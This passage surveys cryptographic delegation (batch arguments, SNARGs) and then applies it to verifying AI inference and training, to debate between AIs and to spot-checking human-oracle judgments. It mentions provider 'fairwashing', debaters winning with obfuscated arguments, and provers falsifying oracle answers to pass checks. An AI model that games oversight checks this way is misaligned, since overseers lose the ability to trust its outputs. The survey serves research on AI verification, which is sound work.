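A single prover holds both questions, although they are encrypted. Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors pointed out in 2004 that this could undermine the method. In 2016 Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi, Ron Rothblum and Daniel Wichs showed that it can, by constructing a multi-prover proof and an encryption scheme that are each secure but together let a single prover cheat.

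### Proofs that withstand no-signaling provers

Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum kept the encryption but changed the multi-prover proof it was used with. They showed that the method is sound if the multi-prover proof is sound against every no-signaling strategy. If a cheater could convince the verifier of a false claim, then encrypting any set of questions, running the cheater and decrypting its replies would give a joint strategy for answering them. This strategy would be no-signaling because the encryption hides the questions, and it would convince the multi-prover verifier of the false claim, contradicting the proof's soundness against such strategies.

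They also had to find proofs this strong. *Delegation for Bounded Space* (2013) covered computations with limited memory. With memory s and an input of length n, the verifier's time is about n plus a polynomial in s. *How to Delegate Computations* (2014) covered every computation. For t steps, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in log t, and the prover's time is polynomial in t. Two provers would not have been enough, because proofs with two no-signaling provers cover only problems solvable with polynomial memory, as Tsuyoshi Ito had shown in 2010.

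The resulting argument takes two messages, the encrypted questions and the encrypted answers. The 2014 theorem assumes a private information retrieval scheme that withstands sub-exponential attacks. Such a scheme lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one, and is easier to build than fully homomorphic encryption. The theorem needs sub-exponential security because encryption hides the questions only from provers with limited computing power, so the answers are only approximately no-signaling. In *Non-Interactive RAM and Batch NP Delegation from any PIR* (2016), Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai reduced the assumption to polynomial-time security. Their version also stays sound if a cheating prover chooses its claim after seeing the encrypted questions.

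The drawback is that verification is private. Only someone with the decryption keys can read the answers, and a prover that had the keys could read the questions and cheat. To show the proof to an auditor, a customer must hand over the keys, and the auditor must trust that the customer never gave them to the server.

Kalai, Paneth and Yang (2019), in *How to Delegate Computations Publicly*, removed this restriction for all polynomial-time computations. They used an unusual form of encryption in which anyone can test whether a ciphertext contains zero, but only the key holder can read it in general. If the verifier's checks are equations, anyone can compute the difference between the two sides under encryption and test whether it is zero. The prover and verifier share a common reference string, a public text that someone must generate honestly in advance. For any fixed ε > 0, the proof length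 can grow as slowly as T^ε. The scheme's security depends on a falsifiable but non-standard assumption about groups with bilinear maps, which are built from elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break the scheme.

### Batch arguments

Two years later, researchers found a simpler way to get public verification, using batch arguments. A batch argument, or BARG, is a single short argument that many statements are all true. Given statements x₁ to x_k and a circuit C, the prover shows that each xᵢ has a witness wᵢ for which C(xᵢ, wᵢ) = 1. For example, statement i could be that message i has a valid digital signature, with the signature as the witness. If each witness has m bits, sending them all takes k·m bits. The length of a good batch argument is polynomial in m and log k, so an argument for a million statements is not much longer than one for a thousand.

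Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021), in *SNARGs for P from LWE*, built the first batch argument of this kind from LWE alone. In the construction described in their slides, *Non-Interactive Batch Arguments and more*, the prover rewrites each witness as a longer text that a verifier can check by reading only a few symbols. The prover arranges the k texts as the rows of a table and commits to each column. It then opens a few columns selected by a hash of the commitments, and every row must pass the check on those columns.

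Fiat–Shamir hashing can fail with ordinary short commitments, so Choudhuri and his co-authors used commitments whose key can hide one row's number. Even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change what it committed to for that row, so the hashing is provably safe there. Nobody can tell whether a key hides a row number, or which one it hides. A cheater that could prove a false statement in row i under an ordinary key could therefore also do so under a key that hides i, which is impossible.

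Each opened column still contains k symbols, so instead of sending the columns, the prover gives a second batch argument that all the rows pass. This argument treats each pair of rows as one statement, which halves the number of statements. After about log k repetitions, only a few statements remain, which the prover can prove directly.

### From a batch argument to a SNARG

The 2016 interactive protocol split a long computation into pieces and proved them together. Batch arguments let the prover do this for every single step, as follows.

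1. It runs the program and hashes the machine's whole state after each step, which gives a list of hashes h₀, h₁, …, h_T. It uses a hash tree, which lets someone who has only the hash check the content of one memory cell, or the effect of changing it. For a memory of 2^30 cells and hashes of 32 bytes, such a check takes 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte.
2. It commits to the list of hashes with a second hash, c, which also allows it to open single entries.
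3. It produces a batch argument for T statements. Statement i is that c opens at positions i − 1 and i to two hashes, and that one step of the program leads from the first to the second. The witness consists of the two hashes, their openings and the few memory cells that the step uses.
4. It sends c, the batch argument, and openings showing that the list starts with the correct initial state and ends with the claimed output.

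The verifier doesn't have to read T statements, because they differ only in the number i.

A batch argument guarantees that each statement has a witness, but the witnesses may contradict one another. Suppose a program starts at 0 and adds 3 four times, so its true states are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. (These states are short enough not to need hashing.) A cheater claims that the result is 13. If c determined the whole list of states, at least one adjacent pair would break the rule. But c is shorter than the list, so many lists share it, and position 3 may have one opening to 9 and another to 10. Statement 3 then has the witness (6, 9), statement 4 has the witness (10, 13), and all four statements are true.

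The solution is again a key that can conceal something, here two positions in the list. At those positions, c determines the value, and someone with a secret trapdoor can read it. The security proof first runs the cheater with a key for positions 0 and 1. The value at position 0 is 0, so the value at position 1 must be 3. When the proof switches to a key for positions 1 and 2, the value at position 1 must still be 3, because a change would reveal which other position the key conceals, so position 2 holds 6. Repeating this step shows that position 4 holds 12, so the claim of 13 fails. To succeed, the cheater would need position 3 to hold 9 when the key also conceals position 2, and 10 when it also conceals position 4. The extracted values are like the answers of no-signaling provers, since the value at one position cannot depend on which other position the key conceals.

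Choudhuri and his co-authors used this construction to obtain the first SNARG for all deterministic polynomial-time computations from a standard assumption. The proof length, reference string length and verification time are polynomial in log T. The construction needs only ordinary LWE and, unlike the non-interactive version of GKR, is not limited to shallow circuits.

### What Kalai and her co-authors added

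Kalai, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Rachel Zhang also showed in 2021 that batch arguments lead to SNARGs, and extended the result to non-deterministic computations with bounded memory. A non-deterministic machine may have several possible next steps, and it accepts if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. According to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026), this result needs sub-exponential LWE, and the proof length is polynomial in the memory S and in log T. Such a machine has no single correct state at each step, so the security proof involves checking whether an extracted state is reachable from the start. This check can take time exponential in S, which is why ordinary LWE is not enough.

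*Rate-1 Non-Interactive Arguments for Batch-NP and Applications* (Devadas, Goyal and colleagues, including Kalai, 2022) shortened the batch argument. In earlier versions from LWE, the proof's length was the length m of one witness multiplied by a factor that depends on the security level and log k. The new version only adds such a term to m. This matters when one batch argument serves as a witness for the next. If each layer makes the proof ten times longer, six layers make it a million times longer, but if each layer adds a kilobyte, they add six kilobytes. The paper uses this to combine many people's signatures into one short signature, and to combine those short signatures again. Assuming LWE, it also gives incrementally verifiable computation, in which the prover updates a short proof after every step instead of starting again.

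Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Batch Arguments and RAM Delegation*, showed how to turn a batch argument only slightly shorter than the list of witnesses into a much shorter one. For example, if its length grows like k^0.99 instead of k, they can reduce it to a length polynomial in m and log k. The conversion uses another tool that exists under several standard assumptions. The shorter batch argument then gives a SNARG for every polynomial-time computation.

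Part of their method goes in the opposite direction and builds batch proofs from delegation proofs. The prover stores all k witnesses in one long memory, hashes it, and gives k short delegation proofs, each showing that one part of the memory holds a valid witness. If each proof is shorter than a witness, this already takes less communication than sending the witnesses. The result gave new SNARGs that don't depend on LWE. One uses bilinear maps, and another combines the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption with the assumption that squares modulo a large composite number are hard to recognise. These SNARGs would be useful if someone broke LWE with an ordinary computer, but none of them would withstand a large quantum computer.

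### Why NP is harder

NP is the class of claims that have a witness anyone can check in polynomial time, such as the round trip on a road map. A SNARG for NP would prove such a claim with a message much shorter than the witness. The construction above does not achieve this in general, because its security proof compares each extracted value with the single correct one, and there is no single correct value when the witness is unknown.

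The XOR game's four conditions have no solution, but a no-signaling strategy satisfies each of them whenever the referee tests it. Values may therefore be consistent wherever the security proof checks them, even though the claim is false. *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a barrier that stood for about ten years. If the security proof can extract ℓ values at a time, the method covers only problems that a deterministic computer can solve in roughly 2^ℓ time.

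Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs found a more general barrier in 2011. They showed that the usual kind of security proof, which uses the attacker only as a black box, cannot establish adaptive soundness for a SNARG covering all of NP from a falsifiable assumption. Adaptive soundness means that soundness holds even if the cheater chooses its claim after seeing the reference string.

Gentry and Wichs compare two programs. The first is an attacker with unlimited computing power that outputs false claims with accepted proofs. The second is an efficient program that outputs true claims with honest proofs, choosing a witness first and then a claim that fits it. For hard problems in NP, no efficient observer can tell the true claims from the false ones. Because the proofs are short, the attacker can choose its fake proofs so that claim and proof together also look to such an observer like the honest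 program's output. A security proof that used the attacker to break an assumption would therefore work with the honest program too, and since that program is efficient, the assumption would already be false. The argument doesn't apply to SNARGs for deterministic polynomial-time computations, because there a security proof can include running the computation to check the claim.

The two ways around the barrier are to allow security proofs that take exponential time and to settle for non-adaptive soundness, in which the false claim is fixed before the reference string is chosen. In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used indistinguishability obfuscation to build a SNARG for NP with non-adaptive soundness. However, its reference string is about as long as the program that checks the witness, and nobody has based such obfuscation on falsifiable assumptions thought to withstand quantum computers.

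### SNARGs from proofs in logic

In *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs*, Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) built a SNARG for part of NP without obfuscation. It covers problems in which every false claim has a short proof, in propositional logic, that no witness exists. One example is the claim that the same secret exponent a satisfies both h = g^a and v = u^a. If g generates the whole group, then u = g^b for some b. Any suitable a would give v = u^a = g^(ab) = h^b, so if v differs from h^b, no such a exists. The number b may be very hard to find, but only the security proof uses it, so it just has to exist.

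Their reference string contains an encrypted circuit. The prover must evaluate it on its witness under encryption and include that evaluation in its hash-and-batch proof. In normal use, the circuit does nothing useful. In the security proof, it is replaced by a circuit that works through the refutation line by line, and the prover cannot tell the difference. Each line follows from a few earlier ones, so extracting a few values at a time is enough to show that every line holds, including the last, which contradicts the claim that the witness is valid.

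This method cannot cover all of NP unless every false claim in NP has a short refutation, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The universal construction uses a different kind of logical proof, which shows that a cryptographic scheme works correctly for honest users. Such proofs are usually simple algebra and exist whether or not the NP claim is true.

Witness encryption gives the clearest example. It locks a message so that anyone with a witness for a given claim can open it. If the claim is false, the message stays hidden. In the simplest version, the reference string contains a locked message inside another layer of encryption, and the prover must unlock it without removing that layer. The logical proof shows that a valid witness always unlocks the message. The security proof uses this to show that if the verifier accepts, even a cheating prover must have produced an encryption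 of the message. For a false claim, that would break the witness encryption.

The final construction needs only a batch argument and fully homomorphic encryption, with no witness encryption. With these, it is non-adaptively sound if there is any SNARG for NP of suitable size whose correctness has a short proof in a standard logical system. Even a two-message argument with a short reply and private verification would be enough. The scheme is the same whichever of these arguments exists, so a successful attack on it would show that none of them does.

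This still does not give a SNARG for all of NP from LWE alone. Jin and his co-authors obtain one by also assuming either the existence of sub-exponentially secure obfuscation or evasive LWE, which is stronger than LWE and not falsifiable. In *Efficient Verification of Computation on Untrusted Platforms*, Kalai calls SNARGs for NP the grand challenge of the field.

### The proofs that blockchains use

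Blockchains already use SNARKs, which are short proofs for NP claims. The K stands for knowledge, since such a proof also shows that the prover knows a witness. In a private payment, for example, the payer proves that a hidden transaction balances and spends money the payer owns. The transaction data are the witness, so a SNARG for deterministic computations would not be enough.

Most deployed SNARKs get this wider coverage by relying on assumptions that Kalai and her co-authors try to avoid. Some follow a construction that Silvio Micali published in 1994. The prover writes out a long proof that a verifier can check by reading a few symbols, commits to it with a hash tree, and uses a hash function to choose which symbols to reveal. The security proof relies on the random oracle model. Other SNARKs use knowledge assumptions. One is that anyone who is given g and h and outputs g^z and h^z must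 know z. No test can establish that an algorithm doesn't know a number, so the assumption is not falsifiable. Such assumptions can still fail. According to the universal SNARG paper, researchers recently broke one that earlier privately verifiable lattice-based SNARGs relied on.

Deployed SNARKs are fast enough for daily use, while the constructions from LWE are so far theoretical. When the verifier knows the whole input to a deterministic program, the LWE constructions have the better-supported guarantee. For claims with a witness, the universal construction is at least as well founded as Micali's. Jin and his co-authors proved that if any hash function makes a version of Micali's scheme non-adaptively sound, theirs is sound too, given LWE and fully homomorphic encryption.

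## Applying the proofs to AI systems, 2023 to 2026

In her ACM ByteCast interview of late 2023, Kalai separated three questions about trusting a language model: whether the company trained the model the way it says it did, whether the training data were good, and whether the model does what it should. She said her methods could address the first question with a short proof that the model is the output of a given program on given data.

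For the other two questions, it was not clear what a proof should establish. If someone claims to have drawn six bits at random, 000000 and 010001 are equally likely results, so the bits alone cannot prove the claim. Proving that training data came from the right distribution is at least as hard. And some requests, such as one for the best way to prevent global warming, have no agreed right answer.

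In August 2025 Kalai pointed out another difference from cloud computing. A cloud customer knows which program the server should run, but an AI user often cannot specify the computation at all. "I just want an answer," she told Woods (2025) in *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Running a trained model is called inference. To prove inference was done correctly, the company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With each reply, the company then proves that the model with those weights produced the text from the given prompt. The proof rules out a secret switch to a cheaper model, but it doesn't show that the text is true or harmless.

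Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which suits the sum-check protocol. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. Let A, B and C be the polynomials that encode the two matrices and their product, as in GKR. At any point (r, s), the correct product satisfies:

C(r, s) = Σ over k of A(r, k) · B(k, s)

Here k runs over the 4,096 columns of the first matrix. A wrong product almost certainly violates the equation at a random point. Sum-check takes 12 rounds to reduce the equation to one value of A and one of B. The prover's extra work is proportional to the number of entries in each matrix, roughly 17 million, so it is small compared with the multiplication itself. For steps that are not sums of products, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

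In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg 2026) reported proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. One graphics processor proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens (word pieces) in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Per parameter and token, this is at least 40 times faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. The proof is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. The security analysis uses the random oracle model, which the 2025 attack showed to be an imperfect guide to security.

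The proof also requires a change to the model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and its results vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. The proof requires a function with exactly one correct output for each input, so Solberg switched the model to integer arithmetic. The integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A company would have to serve the integer version to its customers, because the proof covers only that version.

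Each of these proofs also reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. However, it is limited to 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default a proof certifies only one token of the reply.

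*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that gives up exactness to cut the prover's extra time from minutes to milliseconds. The prover commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks an output neuron at random, recomputes it from the neurons that feed it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the check back to the input. The verifier does not detect a lie if the random path misses every false value, as in the simple descent used to introduce GKR in Kalai's lecture notes.

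The method therefore mainly detects a provider that has substituted a very different model, because the substitution makes many neurons inconsistent with the promised weights. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, all the forgeries that Anchuri and colleagues tried failed, but it remains a conjecture that forging is hard in general. Repeated audits make detection more likely, and a provider with a 10 percent chance of being caught on each query would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection over 100 audited queries. The verifier sees some of the model's internal values, which a company may want to keep secret.

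### Proving claims about training

Training is much harder to prove than inference, because a proof must cover every update to the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider such proofs impractical for language models with current techniques. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

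They propose proving a test result instead. The company commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves what the committed model scores on them. Because the company commits first, it cannot tune the model to the test. The test could measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. The proof shows how the model performs on the chosen texts, but not which training run produced it, so Kalai's question about training remains unanswered for large models.

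An audit is more useful if customers know they are getting the audited model. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one. If the audit and the service use the same commitment, proofs of inference can expose the switch.

South's MIT thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), draws on international policy work and argues for using such proofs in governance. Outsiders could use them to confirm claims about a model's performance or fairness while its weights stay secret. South addresses other risks with different tools, such as secure hardware for private documents that a model consults and credentials that limit what an AI agent may do for its user.

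Proving a reply currently takes so much computing that auditing a sample is more practical than proving every reply. By Solberg's figures, proving one reply in a thousand would add 4 to 5 percent to a provider's computing time. These audits would deter cheating only if the provider could not predict which replies the auditor would choose.

### Human judgment and debate

Whether a model does what it should often depends on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of an AI that writes a long legal contract. A person has to judge whether each passage is correct, but reading the whole contract every time would be impractical. They model this person as an oracle, an outside source that a computation can consult but whose inner workings the proof cannot describe. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

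Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, writing for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it holds for every oracle, a property complexity theorists call relativising. Sum-check and GKR do not work with arbitrary oracles, because the verifier has to evaluate polynomials at points where there are no inputs. In the one-gate example of GKR, the only inputs were at 0 and 1, but the verifier evaluated the input polynomial at 90. A formula has a value at such points, but a lawyer who can assess clauses 0 and 1 of a two-clause contract cannot assess clause 90, because it does not exist.

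Debate between two AIs meets this condition. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements before a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. If one AI claims that all 10,000 clauses of a contract are sound, its opponent can point to a faulty one, and the judge reads only that clause. With optimal play, debate covers every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Shamir's theorem shows the same for a single prover, but unlike the debate result, it doesn't hold with every oracle.

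Chen and colleagues object that this requires two AIs of equal ability, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. Debaters can also win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), rely on a newer protocol meant to avoid this problem. The protocol works only if small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation do not affect its result much.

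With a single prover, no method can work for every computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) considered computations that consult an oracle with random answers. They proved that for any running time t, there are t-step computations that no verifier can check with far fewer than t queries to the oracle, even in an interactive argument.

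In the contract example, suppose the prover falsifies its record of one of the 10,000 judgments and does everything else correctly. A verifier who rereads 100 random clauses has only a 1 percent chance of finding the false entry, but in a debate the opponent would point it out.

### One prover and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For such computations, a single prover is enough:

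1. The prover runs the computation and uses a hash tree to commit to the list of all questions and answers.
2. It gives a short argument that the program, when it receives these answers, asks these questions and reaches the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the list. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

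If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so q spot checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgments and ε is 5 percent. With the paper's choice of 2/ε checks, here 40, the verifier misses every wrong answer with a probability of up to about 13 percent. With 541 checks, that probability falls below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The same 541 checks would be enough for a million judgments. But the saving depends heavily on ε. If the computation tolerates only 10 wrong answers out of 10,000, the verifier has to check more than 9,000 of them for the same certainty.

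Nobody has tested which real oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. Suppose a document passes if at least 9,000 of 10,000 judgments are favourable. If the true number is 8,400, a cheater has to falsify 600 answers, and spot checks will expose the cheating. If the true number is 8,990, ten false answers are enough. A contract in which every clause must be sound is even more vulnerable, because one false answer can hide a faulty clause.

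Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random errors, but a cheating prover can choose which answers to falsify. If five people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, the prover can hide a faulty clause by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers.

Another difficulty is that the honest prover needs all 10,000 answers. If people supplied them, the protocol would save no human work, so in practice an AI would have to predict most of them. An AI that predicts 99 percent of the judgments correctly would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of passing 541 checks, because the verifier rejects at the first mismatch. Mismatches also occur when people answer the same question differently on different days. Allowing a small share of mismatches would help but require more checks.

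This protocol is an argument, but Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Its communication grows with the number of wrong answers the computation tolerates and with the circuit's depth.

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the computation doesn't have to be robust, and one query is enough. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If the answers are right, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z. The verifier picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u), asks the oracle about G(u), and compares its answer with F(u). As in sum-check, this comparison almost certainly reveals a wrong answer.

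The kind of encoding that GKR uses for a layer of gates can turn any database into such an oracle, but the value at a random point generally depends on every entry. Making the query takes the verifier little work, but answering it may require processing the whole database, and a person cannot answer it.

### Updatable proofs and signed answers

AI systems often consult outside sources throughout a long conversation. In November 2026 Goldwasser and Kalai constructed one-message proofs for robust computations. The prover can update the proof after every step without keeping the history. The construction relies on the sub-exponential LWE assumption, and the proof length grows polynomially with the machine's memory. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment project, whose team had raised the oracle objection, helped fund both this paper and the one with Chen and Xi.

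Goldwasser and Kalai both list an affiliation with the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent non-profit. Goldwasser founded it with Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff. RESI aims to define safety properties in advance and design mechanisms whose guarantees researchers can analyse before deployment, as cryptographers did for encryption.

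In the interactive protocol, the prover commits to all its answers before learning which ones the verifier will check. A one-message proof has no later step for revealing this, so the setup chooses the positions to check in advance and hides them in the keys of batch arguments. The verifier uses secret trapdoors to read the answers at those positions from the proof, then compares them with the oracle's. As in the 2014 scheme, verification has to be private, because a prover that knew the positions could give false answers everywhere else.

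The answers that the verifier extracts may not all belong to one consistent run of the program, so the security proof assigns each state of the machine the smallest number of wrong answers with which the program could reach it. This number starts at zero. A correct step cannot raise it, and a wrong answer raises it by at most one. With 10,000 answers and ε at 5 percent, the number for a false final result is at least 500. Goldwasser and Kalai use this to show that each hidden check except the last has about a 5 percent or greater chance of catching a cheater that has passed the earlier ones.

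For updatable proofs, every intermediate state the prover certifies must also be robust, and a robust final result does not guarantee this. For example, one wrong answer changes the exact tally after 1,000 votes, even if the final majority is overwhelming.

Goldwasser and Kalai also show that robustness alone does not allow public verification by a deterministic verifier, one that makes no random choices. In their counterexample, a program sends an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions about its input and outputs the majority answer. Suppose the oracle answers yes to every question and the public verifier checks 500 of the answers. Anyone can run the verifier and see which 500 it checks. A second oracle could answer yes to those 500 questions and no to the other 9,500. The verifier would receive the same answers and accept the same proof, although the majority is now no. The computation is very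 robust in this second case, because more than 4,500 answers would have to be false to produce a majority of yes.

In the full proof, the oracle has to exist before the setup generates the public parameters. The parameters are shorter than the input, so Goldwasser and Kalai give each possible parameter string its own input and prepare a trap for some of these inputs in advance. The cheater then chooses the input that matches the actual parameters. The theorem applies to proofs of any length, as long as the parameters are much shorter than the input and the verifier makes far fewer queries than the program. It does not cover a verifier that chooses its checks at random after receiving the proof.

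Their remedy is to have the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The prover then shows that every answer it used has a valid signature. Anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle. The computation need not be robust, so this would work even for the contract in which every clause matters. A proof of a false claim would contain a forged signature, which the security proof could extract.

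Using signed oracles does not reduce the work of the people who judge the clauses, because someone must make and sign every judgment the program uses. Signed oracles are therefore better suited to databases and online services, which can sign answers automatically, than to scarce human expertise.

In all these protocols, the proof shows that the computation agrees with the oracle, not that the oracle is right. A signature on a false database entry is still valid, and someone misled by an AI will confirm the mistaken judgment in a spot check. Debate has the same limitation, and Buhl and her co-authors explicitly assume that the human input is good enough.

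The verifier also needs a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when nobody can supply that description. The AI user Kalai described in 2025 is in this situation.
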